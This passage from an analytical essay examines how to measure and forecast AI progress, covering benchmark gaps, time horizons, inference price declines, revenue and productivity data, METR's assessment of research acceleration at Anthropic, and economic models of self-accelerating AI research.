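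For forecasting, it matters more whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the grader's, but the evidence is weak. When METR kept only models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. The experiment is good evidence that the benchmark overstated how much usable work those models could do, but not that it overstated how fast they were improving.

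### Naam's case against the time-horizon charts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that data from inside AI companies contradict the charts of time horizons, the length of task a model can complete. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The METR time horizons converted from capability scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts imply.

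One way to test this is to apply METR's own formula to OpenAI's published success rates. Take three hours or so as the typical length in the two-to-four-hour group, and about twice that in the next group (strictly, the geometric midpoints, 2.8 and 5.7 hours). The fitted curves give these horizons:

| Chance of success | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
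| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's and has hardly grown, but the 50% horizon has more than doubled. It grew almost as fast as the horizon on METR's own tasks, which METR found doubled every 3.6 months. Each curve rests on only two success rates, and the 80% figures extrapolate from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes, so they are very rough. Still, Naam's conclusion about growth seems to depend heavily on the 80% threshold.

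Failures unrelated to task length reduce the horizon most at high success thresholds. The invented model from earlier has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. If 15% of the requests it receives are impossible or too ambiguous to complete, its 50% horizon drops to 2.8 hours and its 80% horizon to about 15 minutes. Naam raises the OpenAI estimate to allow for such requests, but doesn't describe the Google estimate as adjusted.

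The two sources also measure human time differently. METR's times are for somebody new to the project, and people who know the project can be much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Naam acknowledges that this difference in familiarity could account for a gap of up to tenfold. At the 50% threshold, METR's best public result of 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours, so familiarity might explain most of the gap if OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the work, which isn't certain.

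Naam's doubts about the level of ability are fair. METR itself expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't even fall as projects get longer. Agents can produce in minutes digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. But the data don't show slow improvement at real work, since automation of the same freelance projects rose more than 16-fold in about a year.

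### The price of a fixed level of performance

The second measure is how quickly the price of AI output of a given quality falls. It resembles catch-up progress but uses the price of running a model instead of the compute needed to train one.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with historical prices from April 2024 to late 2025. It used the cost of running the whole benchmark because the price per token doesn't reflect how many tokens a model uses. If a new model's tokens cost a tenth as much but it uses five times as many to reason, each answer costs half as much.

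They then fitted a formula of this kind:

log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × t

Here logit(score) is the logarithm of score/(1 − score), t is the date, and c is the yearly change in log price among models of equal skill. The main estimate leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. On science questions and competition mathematics, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The estimated price also fell for programming, but there were so few results that they were also consistent with no fall.

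Prices can fall without better methods, for example when competition forces a company to accept a smaller profit, though this can only continue until the profit is gone. To remove this effect, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone with suitable chips can run these and sell access, so a host that charges far more than its costs should lose customers to a cheaper one.

Hardware also gets cheaper, so they divided the remaining fall by the fall in hardware prices. For example, if the price of using open models fell 4.2-fold in a year and the price of the same calculation fell 1.4-fold on new chips, better methods would account for the remaining factor of 3. Their actual estimate of this remainder is also about 3-fold a year.

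Like the other remainders in this field, this estimate depends on how well the researchers measured everything else. An earlier version of the work, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, avoided the hardware correction by comparing what hosts were then charging for old and new models, since hosts would run both on current chips. A regression showed prices for open models falling 3-fold to 4-fold a year, while sorting the models into bands of similar quality gave about 12-fold. In the online discussion, a commenter pointed out that hosts may charge extra for fast responses, or keep prices above cost to signal quality. A steady markup wouldn't affect the trend, but a shrinking one would be mistaken for an improvement in methods.

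How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. The price of models in the highest band on the science test fell 31-fold a year, while in the lowest band it fell 1.7-fold. A single average is therefore a poor guide to how quickly today's best abilities will become cheap.

Total costs can rise even while each level of performance gets cheaper to reach. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark had stayed flat or gone up because testers moved to larger models that reason for longer. A company's AI bill could stay flat or rise for the same reason.

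### A price index with a new ability

To combine many prices, statisticians choose a basket of goods and compare its cost at two dates. Suppose a firm needs the following work each year:

| Task | Number | Cheapest AI, year 1 | Cheapest AI, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize a report | 100 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Translate a letter | 50 | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Draw a floor plan | 5 | Not possible | $20.00 |

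An index of AI prices can include only the first two tasks, because floor plans have no AI price in year 1. The basket's cost falls from $200 to $45, so the index drops from 100 to 22.5 and records a saving of $155.

But the firm used to pay a person $400 for each floor plan. Its costs including floor plans fall from $2,200 to $145, a saving of $2,055, and the index of AI prices leaves out more than 90% of that saving. If an AI floor plan costs $10 in year 3, a statistician can add it to the index and record the fall from $20 to $10, but the index will never include the earlier fall from $400 to $20.

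The same problem affects estimates at a fixed benchmark score. Anthropic charges less per token for Claude Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and the newer model scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index leaderboard, compared with 17.9% for the older one. A price index would capture the lower price but not the projects that no earlier model could finish.

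Mazeika and colleagues get around this with a measure they call autoflation. For each project in their fixed basket, they take the cheapest acceptable result, whether from a person or an AI, and calculate how far the total cost has fallen:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of cheapest acceptable prices) / (sum of human prices)

In the example above, treating floor plans this way gives the full saving. But the formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. A client usually has to pay for an attempt and inspect it before knowing whether it worked.

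Human prices also have limits as a starting point. A customer who buys five plans at $20 each might have bought only one at $400, so valuing the other four at $400 each would exaggerate the benefit. Some tasks, such as reading a million documents overnight, have no human price. Economists then try to estimate the price at which nobody would have bought the service, which requires guessing at demand they never observed.

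### Revenue

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue a favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. Customers who spend more on AI are probably getting something more useful. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

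Total revenue growth can speed up like this even when no company's growth does. Suppose one company starts with $10 billion and triples its revenue each year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold each year. Over three years, their combined revenue goes from $11 billion to $40 billion, $190 billion and then $1,270 billion, so its annual growth factor rises from 3.6 to 4.8 and then 6.7. Todd thinks something similar has happened as Anthropic, growing about tenfold a year, caught up with OpenAI, growing threefold to fourfold.

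Revenue also depends on accounting choices, such as whether a developer counts sales through partners in full. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company passes $30 to the developer, the developer's revenue is $100 if it counts the full sale and $30 if it counts only what it receives. A forecaster who compared an older figure from the first method with a newer one from the second would mistake the change in method for a sharp fall in revenue.

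Revenue also doesn't measure the value to users. In the floor-plan example, the customer's saving is 19 times the developer's revenue. If competition cuts the price of AI to a fifth and customers use three times as much, the customers are better off but revenue falls by 40%. People who use a free chatbot add nothing to subscription revenue. Todd acknowledges that price and value can differ, but argues that competition from open models makes price more likely to understate value than overstate it. That makes revenue a cautious estimate of value for customers who know what they are getting, but many companies are still experimenting and may not know yet.

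Asking users what they would give up to keep a tool comes closer to measuring its value. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are hypothetical choices by people who build the product, but they are better evidence of usefulness than the $2,400 of AI that the median researcher used each day in October, which measures only consumption at list prices.

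Revenue is an even weaker measure of innovation. It can rise because a company hires more salespeople, raises its prices or gets more chips to serve waiting customers. Innovation also doesn't always raise revenue. If a developer gives existing subscribers a much better model for the same monthly fee, its revenue from them stays the same.

### Productivity and output

If AI does a lot of useful work, the economy should eventually produce more from the same resources. Economists usually measure this with total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital don't explain. A standard formula is:

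output = A × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

A is total factor productivity. If output grows 3%, capital 4% and hours of labour 1%, the inputs account for 4/3 + 2/3 = 2 percentage points of growth, and productivity growth is the remaining 1 point. An economist who underestimated the growth of capital by 1.5 points would overestimate productivity growth by half a point.

Companies are buying large amounts of capital for AI. Building a data center adds to a country's output in the year of construction, even if nobody ever does anything useful with it. Growth in output during a construction boom is therefore not by itself evidence that AI has made anyone more productive.

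Measured gains can be small even when the actual gains are large. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If the firm in the earlier example buys five floor plans for $100 instead of $2,000, and the price index misses the price drop, the statistics show a fall in the output of floor plans even though the firm received the same five. Productivity statistics can therefore miss new abilities that the price index doesn't capture.

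Company surveys are more direct, but a yes-or-no question about whether AI has had any effect on operating profit counts a tiny effect the same as a huge one. The share of companies answering yes could stay flat while the effects grow at companies that already had them. Profits also may not rise if every company in an industry adopts the same tool and competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. Still, a flat share during a year of rapid progress on tests would suggest that new AI abilities take time to affect profits.

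### The delay before new abilities spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that we should expect such delays. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, adoption, and diffusion. People and organizations have to change how they work before they get most of the benefit, and this takes as long as they need to adapt. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to make factories much more productive. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they also redesigned their buildings and reorganized production.

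One reply is that people have taken up AI much faster than electricity. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by November 2023, within a year of its release. It needed no new wiring, since users already had phones and computers.

The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. On those figures, people were fast to try AI but much slower to rely on it.

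Diffusion can be very quick when the users are also the developers. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work, up from less than one before June. These figures measure activity rather than results, but they show that an organization can change its habits within months if its staff understand the tools and can afford to use them.

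Clients also change what they ask for. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. A fixed set of old projects, like the one in the Remote Labor Index, will gradually become less typical of what people pay for.

Forecasters reading economic data should account for the delay between when a useful AI ability appears and when it spreads. If that delay were always five years, this year's productivity figures would mostly reflect AI from five years ago, but their growth rate would not be distorted. If the delay shrank to two years, several years of innovations would show up in the statistics at about the same time, and productivity growth would speed up even if AI were improving no faster than before.

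## What it means for progress to double or triple its speed

Forecasters often ask whether AI could double or triple the speed of its own progress. If a quantity grows by some factor each year, doubling its speed of growth means squaring that factor, and tripling the speed means cubing it. Suppose effective compute, which combines physical compute with gains in efficiency, has been growing 10-fold a year, or 2.30 log points. Tripling that speed would mean growth of 6.91 log points, or 1,000-fold, a year. Tripling the yearly factor to 30-fold would raise the speed to only about one and a half times its old level.

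A forecasting study in 2025 and a safety threshold at Anthropic both tried to define such a change precisely enough to use.

### A tripling, as a forecasting question

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a pilot study that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran in August 2025. They surveyed 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in general forecasting contests.

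The main question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. At 10-fold a year, effective compute grows a millionfold in six years. Growing that much in two years would require 1,000-fold growth a year, or 10-fold every four months.

The 10-fold rate is only a round number, and any error in it is cubed. Suppose physical compute grew 4-fold a year, and take the middle and both ends of the range in Epoch AI's 2024 preprint for yearly gains in efficiency:

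| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Growth needed for a tripling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 7-fold | about 370-fold |
| 2.8-fold | 11-fold | about 1,400-fold |
| 5.3-fold | 21-fold | about 9,500-fold |

Two forecasters could agree about what will happen by 2029 and still disagree about whether it counts as tripling the speed of progress, because they disagree about what happened before 2024.

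METR also explained the tripling less formally, as a year that brings as much improvement as the previous three, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. Those three years run from 2022 to 2025, a different baseline from the one in the formal definition. If effective compute grew 10-fold a year over the formal baseline and 15-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, a year would need 1,000-fold growth to count as a tripling under the formal definition and about 3,400-fold under the informal one.

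### "The same performance"

METR compared an old model with a new one by asking how much more compute a team would have needed to match the new model using algorithms from the old model's time. The hypothetical team gets about three months to adapt those algorithms to the extra compute.

The three months matter because methods that suit a small run often need changes in a large one. An imaginary team in 2020 might have followed OpenAI's advice to put most extra compute into model size. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting that mistake improved efficiency about 7-fold at 10²³ operations. The answer therefore varies by a factor of up to seven depending on whether the team would have noticed the mistake within three months, which nobody can test.

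The other difficulty is deciding when two models perform equally well. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from post-training, and no single benchmark covers such a wide range of ability. METR's solution was to imagine a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and their own investigations to judge the models' relative economic value.

This is a sensible way to explain the idea to forecasters, since it covers everything that makes a model useful. But it would be hard to settle a bet this way. The panel doesn't exist, and its members would have to agree on the value of a model that nobody built, trained on far more compute than anyone had at the time.

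### What the forecasters expected

The median expert put the chance of a tripling by 2029 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. Both groups thought that post-training was the part of effective compute most likely to speed up sharply, and that physical compute was unlikely to do so.

METR then asked for the probability of a tripling if certain results came in first:

| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
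|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats people on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more sceptical |

RE-Bench made little difference because many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027. METR concludes that the month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement, and the gap between the medians shrinks from 12 points to 2.5. But nearly all of the movement came from the superforecasters. The experts may have already expected AI to succeed at such projects, or they may have thought success there would be weak evidence about the pace of progress. With only eight experts, the small change in their median could also be chance.

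The experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about what a tripling would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of global energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them remained.

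Some of this disagreement was about what the terms meant. The experts generally took a tripling to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. METR saw signs that participants had interpreted the terms differently despite the long definition, and warns that some of the medians are fragile because answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The pilot is therefore weak evidence about the probability of a tripling. It more strongly supports the conclusion that forecasters can picture different events even when given a careful definition.

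### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic needs a definition for a different purpose, because its responsible scaling policy ties safeguards to what its models can do. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that in 2025 the triggers included a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and one that could make scaling accelerate too much. Testers can check whether a model can do the researcher's job before release, but acceleration depends on the pace of progress, which takes time to measure.

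Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, describes the current threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough for the company to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but, according to Benzinga (2026), it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It lowered its confidence in that judgement because models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

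A change in pace also takes time to measure. Suppose a company's best models gain 14 points a year on an index, and the pace suddenly doubles to 28. After three months, the best model is only 3.5 points ahead of the old trend, which is about the margin of error on a single model in Epoch AI's public index. The difference would take most of a year to become obvious, and the company would have been past its threshold all that time. To have safeguards ready in time, a company has to act on a forecast of the pace.

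### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to investigate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* came out on November 5, after about 11 weeks of work. The material that Zvi quotes from it lists what METR could use:

- benchmark scores for internal models
- records of training compute and efficiency
- staff surveys and counts of merged code
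- about 15 interviews with key staff

Anthropic withheld a small number of items that it considered too sensitive.

In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders with METR's conclusions and only part of the evidence for them.

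The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an independent summary of the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. To estimate how much progress has sped up, analysts fit two straight segments to the scores over time and divide the second slope by the first.

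METR found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the index used to gain 10 points a year, it now gains 19. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider because it also includes uncertainty beyond the fitted slope, such as whether the index is a good guide to ability. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's own team disagreed to some extent.

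METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out. Rodriguez reports that almost every version gave a figure of around two. This agreement rules out some kinds of error, but every version still relied on scores from tasks that are easy to grade and compared Anthropic with its own past.

The ratio depends heavily on which past period is used for comparison. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If a normal pace would have been 30% faster, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies', so it may have been partly catching up. Tadepalli checked this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by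 it.

An earlier baseline could have the opposite effect. Epoch AI had already found a 90% acceleration in the public ECI from April 2024, almost exactly when METR's baseline begins. If both changes applied to one series, the pace in late 2026 would be about 3.6 times the pace before April 2024 (1.9 × 1.9). This product is an illustration rather than a measured result, because the two figures come from different indexes and different groups of companies. But it shows how two people could agree on every model's score while one says the pace of progress has doubled and the other says it has more than tripled.

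### Models that nobody outside can use

Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put the ratio at 1.7. Infobae says METR's figure is higher because it includes new, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express lists three of these, with training runs that ended between July and October 2026. Zvi thinks that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but that the internal models make this argument untenable.

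Including internal models is right if the aim is to learn how fast a company is moving, since they are its real frontier, but older and newer models must be dated the same way. Suppose a company always releases models three months after training ends. If an analyst dates the older models by release and the newest by the end of training, a year of progress will seem to have taken nine months, and the pace will appear to have risen by a third even though it hasn't changed.

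The philosopher Toby Ord reads the scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. On the index that used to gain 10 points a year, that would mean roughly 14 points of continuing growth and 5 points that won't recur. Both readings fit the past year about equally well, but the first implies a gain of 19 points over the next year, while Ord's implies 14.

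Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were the main evidence Anthropic left unredacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That should carry some weight, because METR had less reason than Anthropic to want a particular answer. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Still, a reader can't weigh Ord's objection against evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

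The index may also understate the change. Rodriguez notes that scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, even though during the same period AI began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start it in late 2025, but METR doesn't think these can explain why it lasted. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

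The bend comes at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help, so the timing fits. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year. But the timing isn't enough to support a figure as exact as 80%, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for it. Infobae reports that METR considers the number very uncertain.

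The 80% figure matters for Anthropic's threshold because "two years of progress in one" can mean at least three things. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2.

| Meaning of the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Present pace divided by the old pace | 2.0 |
| Old pace plus only the part that AI added | 1.8 |
| Present pace divided by the present pace without AI | 1.7 |

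Only the first ratio reaches 2. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the last ratio would reach 2 only once the pace was about 2.7 times the old one, which is still within METR's range. Anthropic's August statement, as Benzinga reported it, used the last ratio. The slope of an index measures the first.

According to KSL, METR also reviewed public and private versions of the August report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. The public version said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The public statement was literally true, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the figure was to 2. The interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning.

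A threshold like this therefore also needs a rule for uncertainty. A cautious company would act as soon as it could no longer rule out a doubling, which would have been well before the estimate reached 1.97. A company that waited until it was 95% sure would still be waiting in November. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in its latest filing for a stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models. The company said only that it was evaluating the implications.

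### Faster researchers and faster progress

Measures of individual work give much larger numbers. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought.

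Even if every answer were accurate, a company of 12-fold faster researchers would not make 12-fold faster progress. Take an invented company where the 12-fold figure is true of the tasks that researchers do with AI:

| Step | Assumption | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | As reported | 12 |
| All of a researcher's work | A fifth of the original working time goes to meetings and decisions that AI doesn't speed up | 3.8 |
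| The company's research | Labour and compute for experiments count equally, and compute hasn't changed | 1.9 |
| Total progress in capability | Better algorithms and data supply 55% of progress, and growth in training compute supplies the rest | 1.5 |

In the second row, work that used to take 100 hours now takes 20 hours plus 80/12, or about 27 hours, which is 3.8 times as fast. The third row takes the square root, because doubling the labour without doubling the experiments produces less than double the research. The last row is 0.45 + 0.55 × 1.9, and its 55% is close to what Ho and colleagues' formula implies for leading models. The other shares are invented, so the result isn't evidence for or against METR's estimate. The calculation also ignores the likelihood that ideas get harder to find, which would lower the result further.

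If training compute supplies 45% of progress and its growth hasn't sped up, algorithms and data must improve about 2.6 times as fast to make total progress 1.9 times as fast. A forecast of algorithmic progress therefore can't use the 1.9 figure directly.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a stricter definition of what staff might mean by such claims. By this definition, AI makes labour four times as fast if the company would be equally happy with its AI tools or with no AI but four hours of work from every technical employee for each hour that passes. The comparison covers meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood Research thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic's models gave a fourfold speed-up by this standard. Someone who says "four times" in a quick poll probably isn't making that comparison, and may be thinking of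 a task that went especially well.

Merged code is easier to count than productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as in the years before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. AI can write long code where a person would have written a short function, and engineers may now build minor tools that weren't worth building before.

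Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the figure implies for researchers, using several standard economic models and assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. In all of the models, coding agents more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

A simple formula of this type shows how an 8-fold increase in code can lead to only about a doubling of research output. Suppose output is proportional to code^0.4 × other work^0.6. If code rises 8-fold and other work stays the same, output rises by 8^0.4, or 2.3-fold. If half of the new total is padding, useful code has risen only 4-fold and output 1.7-fold. The assumption about code quality can therefore determine whether output more than doubles. Both figures are for one researcher's output, which is two rows above the company's total progress in the table.

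### Google DeepMind and a speed-up that doesn't show

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, published by Decrypt in October 2026, reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organizational investment.

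Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International published his remarks on November 29 in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The situation may have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. But both statements can also be true, because a steady trend is evidence against acceleration, but not against a large contribution from AI. Suppose that ideas are getting harder to find, so that the pace would have dropped from 1 to 0.7 without AI, and that AI has kept it at 1. The index would then rise as steadily as before, even though AI was making progress about 1.4 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

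The reports on the pace of progress in 2026 differ in scale and baseline as well as in company:

| Measure | Compared with | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Its models before February 2026 | 7.1-fold |
| Anthropic's capability index | Its models before October 2025 | 1.9-fold |
| METR's time horizons, in doublings | METR's original seven-month trend | 1.9-fold |
| METR's time horizons, in doublings | METR's previous estimate for recent models | None |
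| Google DeepMind's capability index | Its own earlier trend | Not significant |

The two rows on time horizons differ only in their baseline. That difference could decide whether a 2025 forecast that "AI progress will double its speed by the end of 2026" was right.

### Writing a question that someone can settle

A better question for next year might be: "Will the highest ECI score of any publicly released model rise by at least 28 points during 2027?" Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that reasoning models were gaining 14 points a year, so 28 points would be a doubling. The question leaves out the cause of the rise on purpose, since outsiders have no way to settle that. Anyone who writes such a question should fix five things in advance:

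- Scale: Name the index, the version and the unit. Take both the starting and final scores from the same edition, published after the year ends.
- Baseline: Give the old pace as a number, such as 14 points a year. If the question refers only to "the historical rate", a later revision of the history can move the bar after people have made their forecasts.
- Whose models: Say whether the question covers one company or all of them, and whether internal models count. Date every model in the same way. A release that slips from December to January can change the answer, so an average over two years is safer than a single year.
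- Who judges: Name an organization that will publish the answer, and a substitute in case it stops. METR's assessment could settle a question about what METR will conclude, but such a question also depends on whether Anthropic grants access again.
- Saturation: Decide what happens if the best models come close to the maximum score on most of the benchmarks. The question could switch to a named successor index, provided enough models have taken both, or the organizers could cancel it. Without such a rule, a flat score at the top of the scale would count as a slowdown.

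## How the definition changes a forecast of self-accelerating progress

METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but this doesn't show that its progress would keep speeding up by itself, because Anthropic wasn't holding its compute and staff fixed. A self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if a company stopped adding chips and people, since each improvement in AI would speed up the search for the next one. Economists have built several models to forecast whether this can happen, and the answer depends heavily on what they count as innovation.

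Recursive self-improvement, the popular name for self-accelerating progress, covers several different forecasts. METR's note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that some people use the term whenever models help to build better models, which already happens. Others require this feedback to be strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Anthropic reserves the term for AI that can develop its own successor without human help. A company could have such an AI and still see its progress slow, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI's research ability.

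### The idea-production equation

Most of the models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises.
- R is research input, such as the number of researchers.
- λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast.
- β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.
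- δ is a constant that depends on the units.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If research input stays the same, growth slows as technology advances. For A to grow at a steady rate, R has to keep growing too, and the two growth rates then have a fixed ratio:

returns to research = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

A forecaster can estimate this ratio from two observed growth rates without knowing λ or β separately. Returns of 2 mean that technology doubles twice each time research input doubles.

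Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that A measures how efficiently AI researchers run. Doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if the returns, λ/β, are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. Once they have written enough papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run twice as many of them:

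| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if progress slows | Time | Papers needed if progress accelerates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Progress slows when each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last (returns of about 0.6) and accelerates when it needs only one and a half times as many (returns of about 1.7), though ideas get harder to find in both cases. Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, but physical limits would stop it first. Slowing progress can still be fast for a while. Forethought calculates that software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year with returns of 0.7 and a first doubling time of one month.

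Forecasters still have to choose what A measures. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that AI papers and patents had doubled about every ten years over the long run, while an index built from machine-learning benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. For the same growth in research input, the benchmark index would imply returns three to four times as high. Some of the gap comes from the period covered, since patents grew about as fast as the benchmark index after 2012.

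### Tadepalli's two conditions

When R is a single number, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress:

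- Efficiency is the research output that AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.
- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

Compute here means only the compute that runs AI researchers. It doesn't include training runs or experiments.

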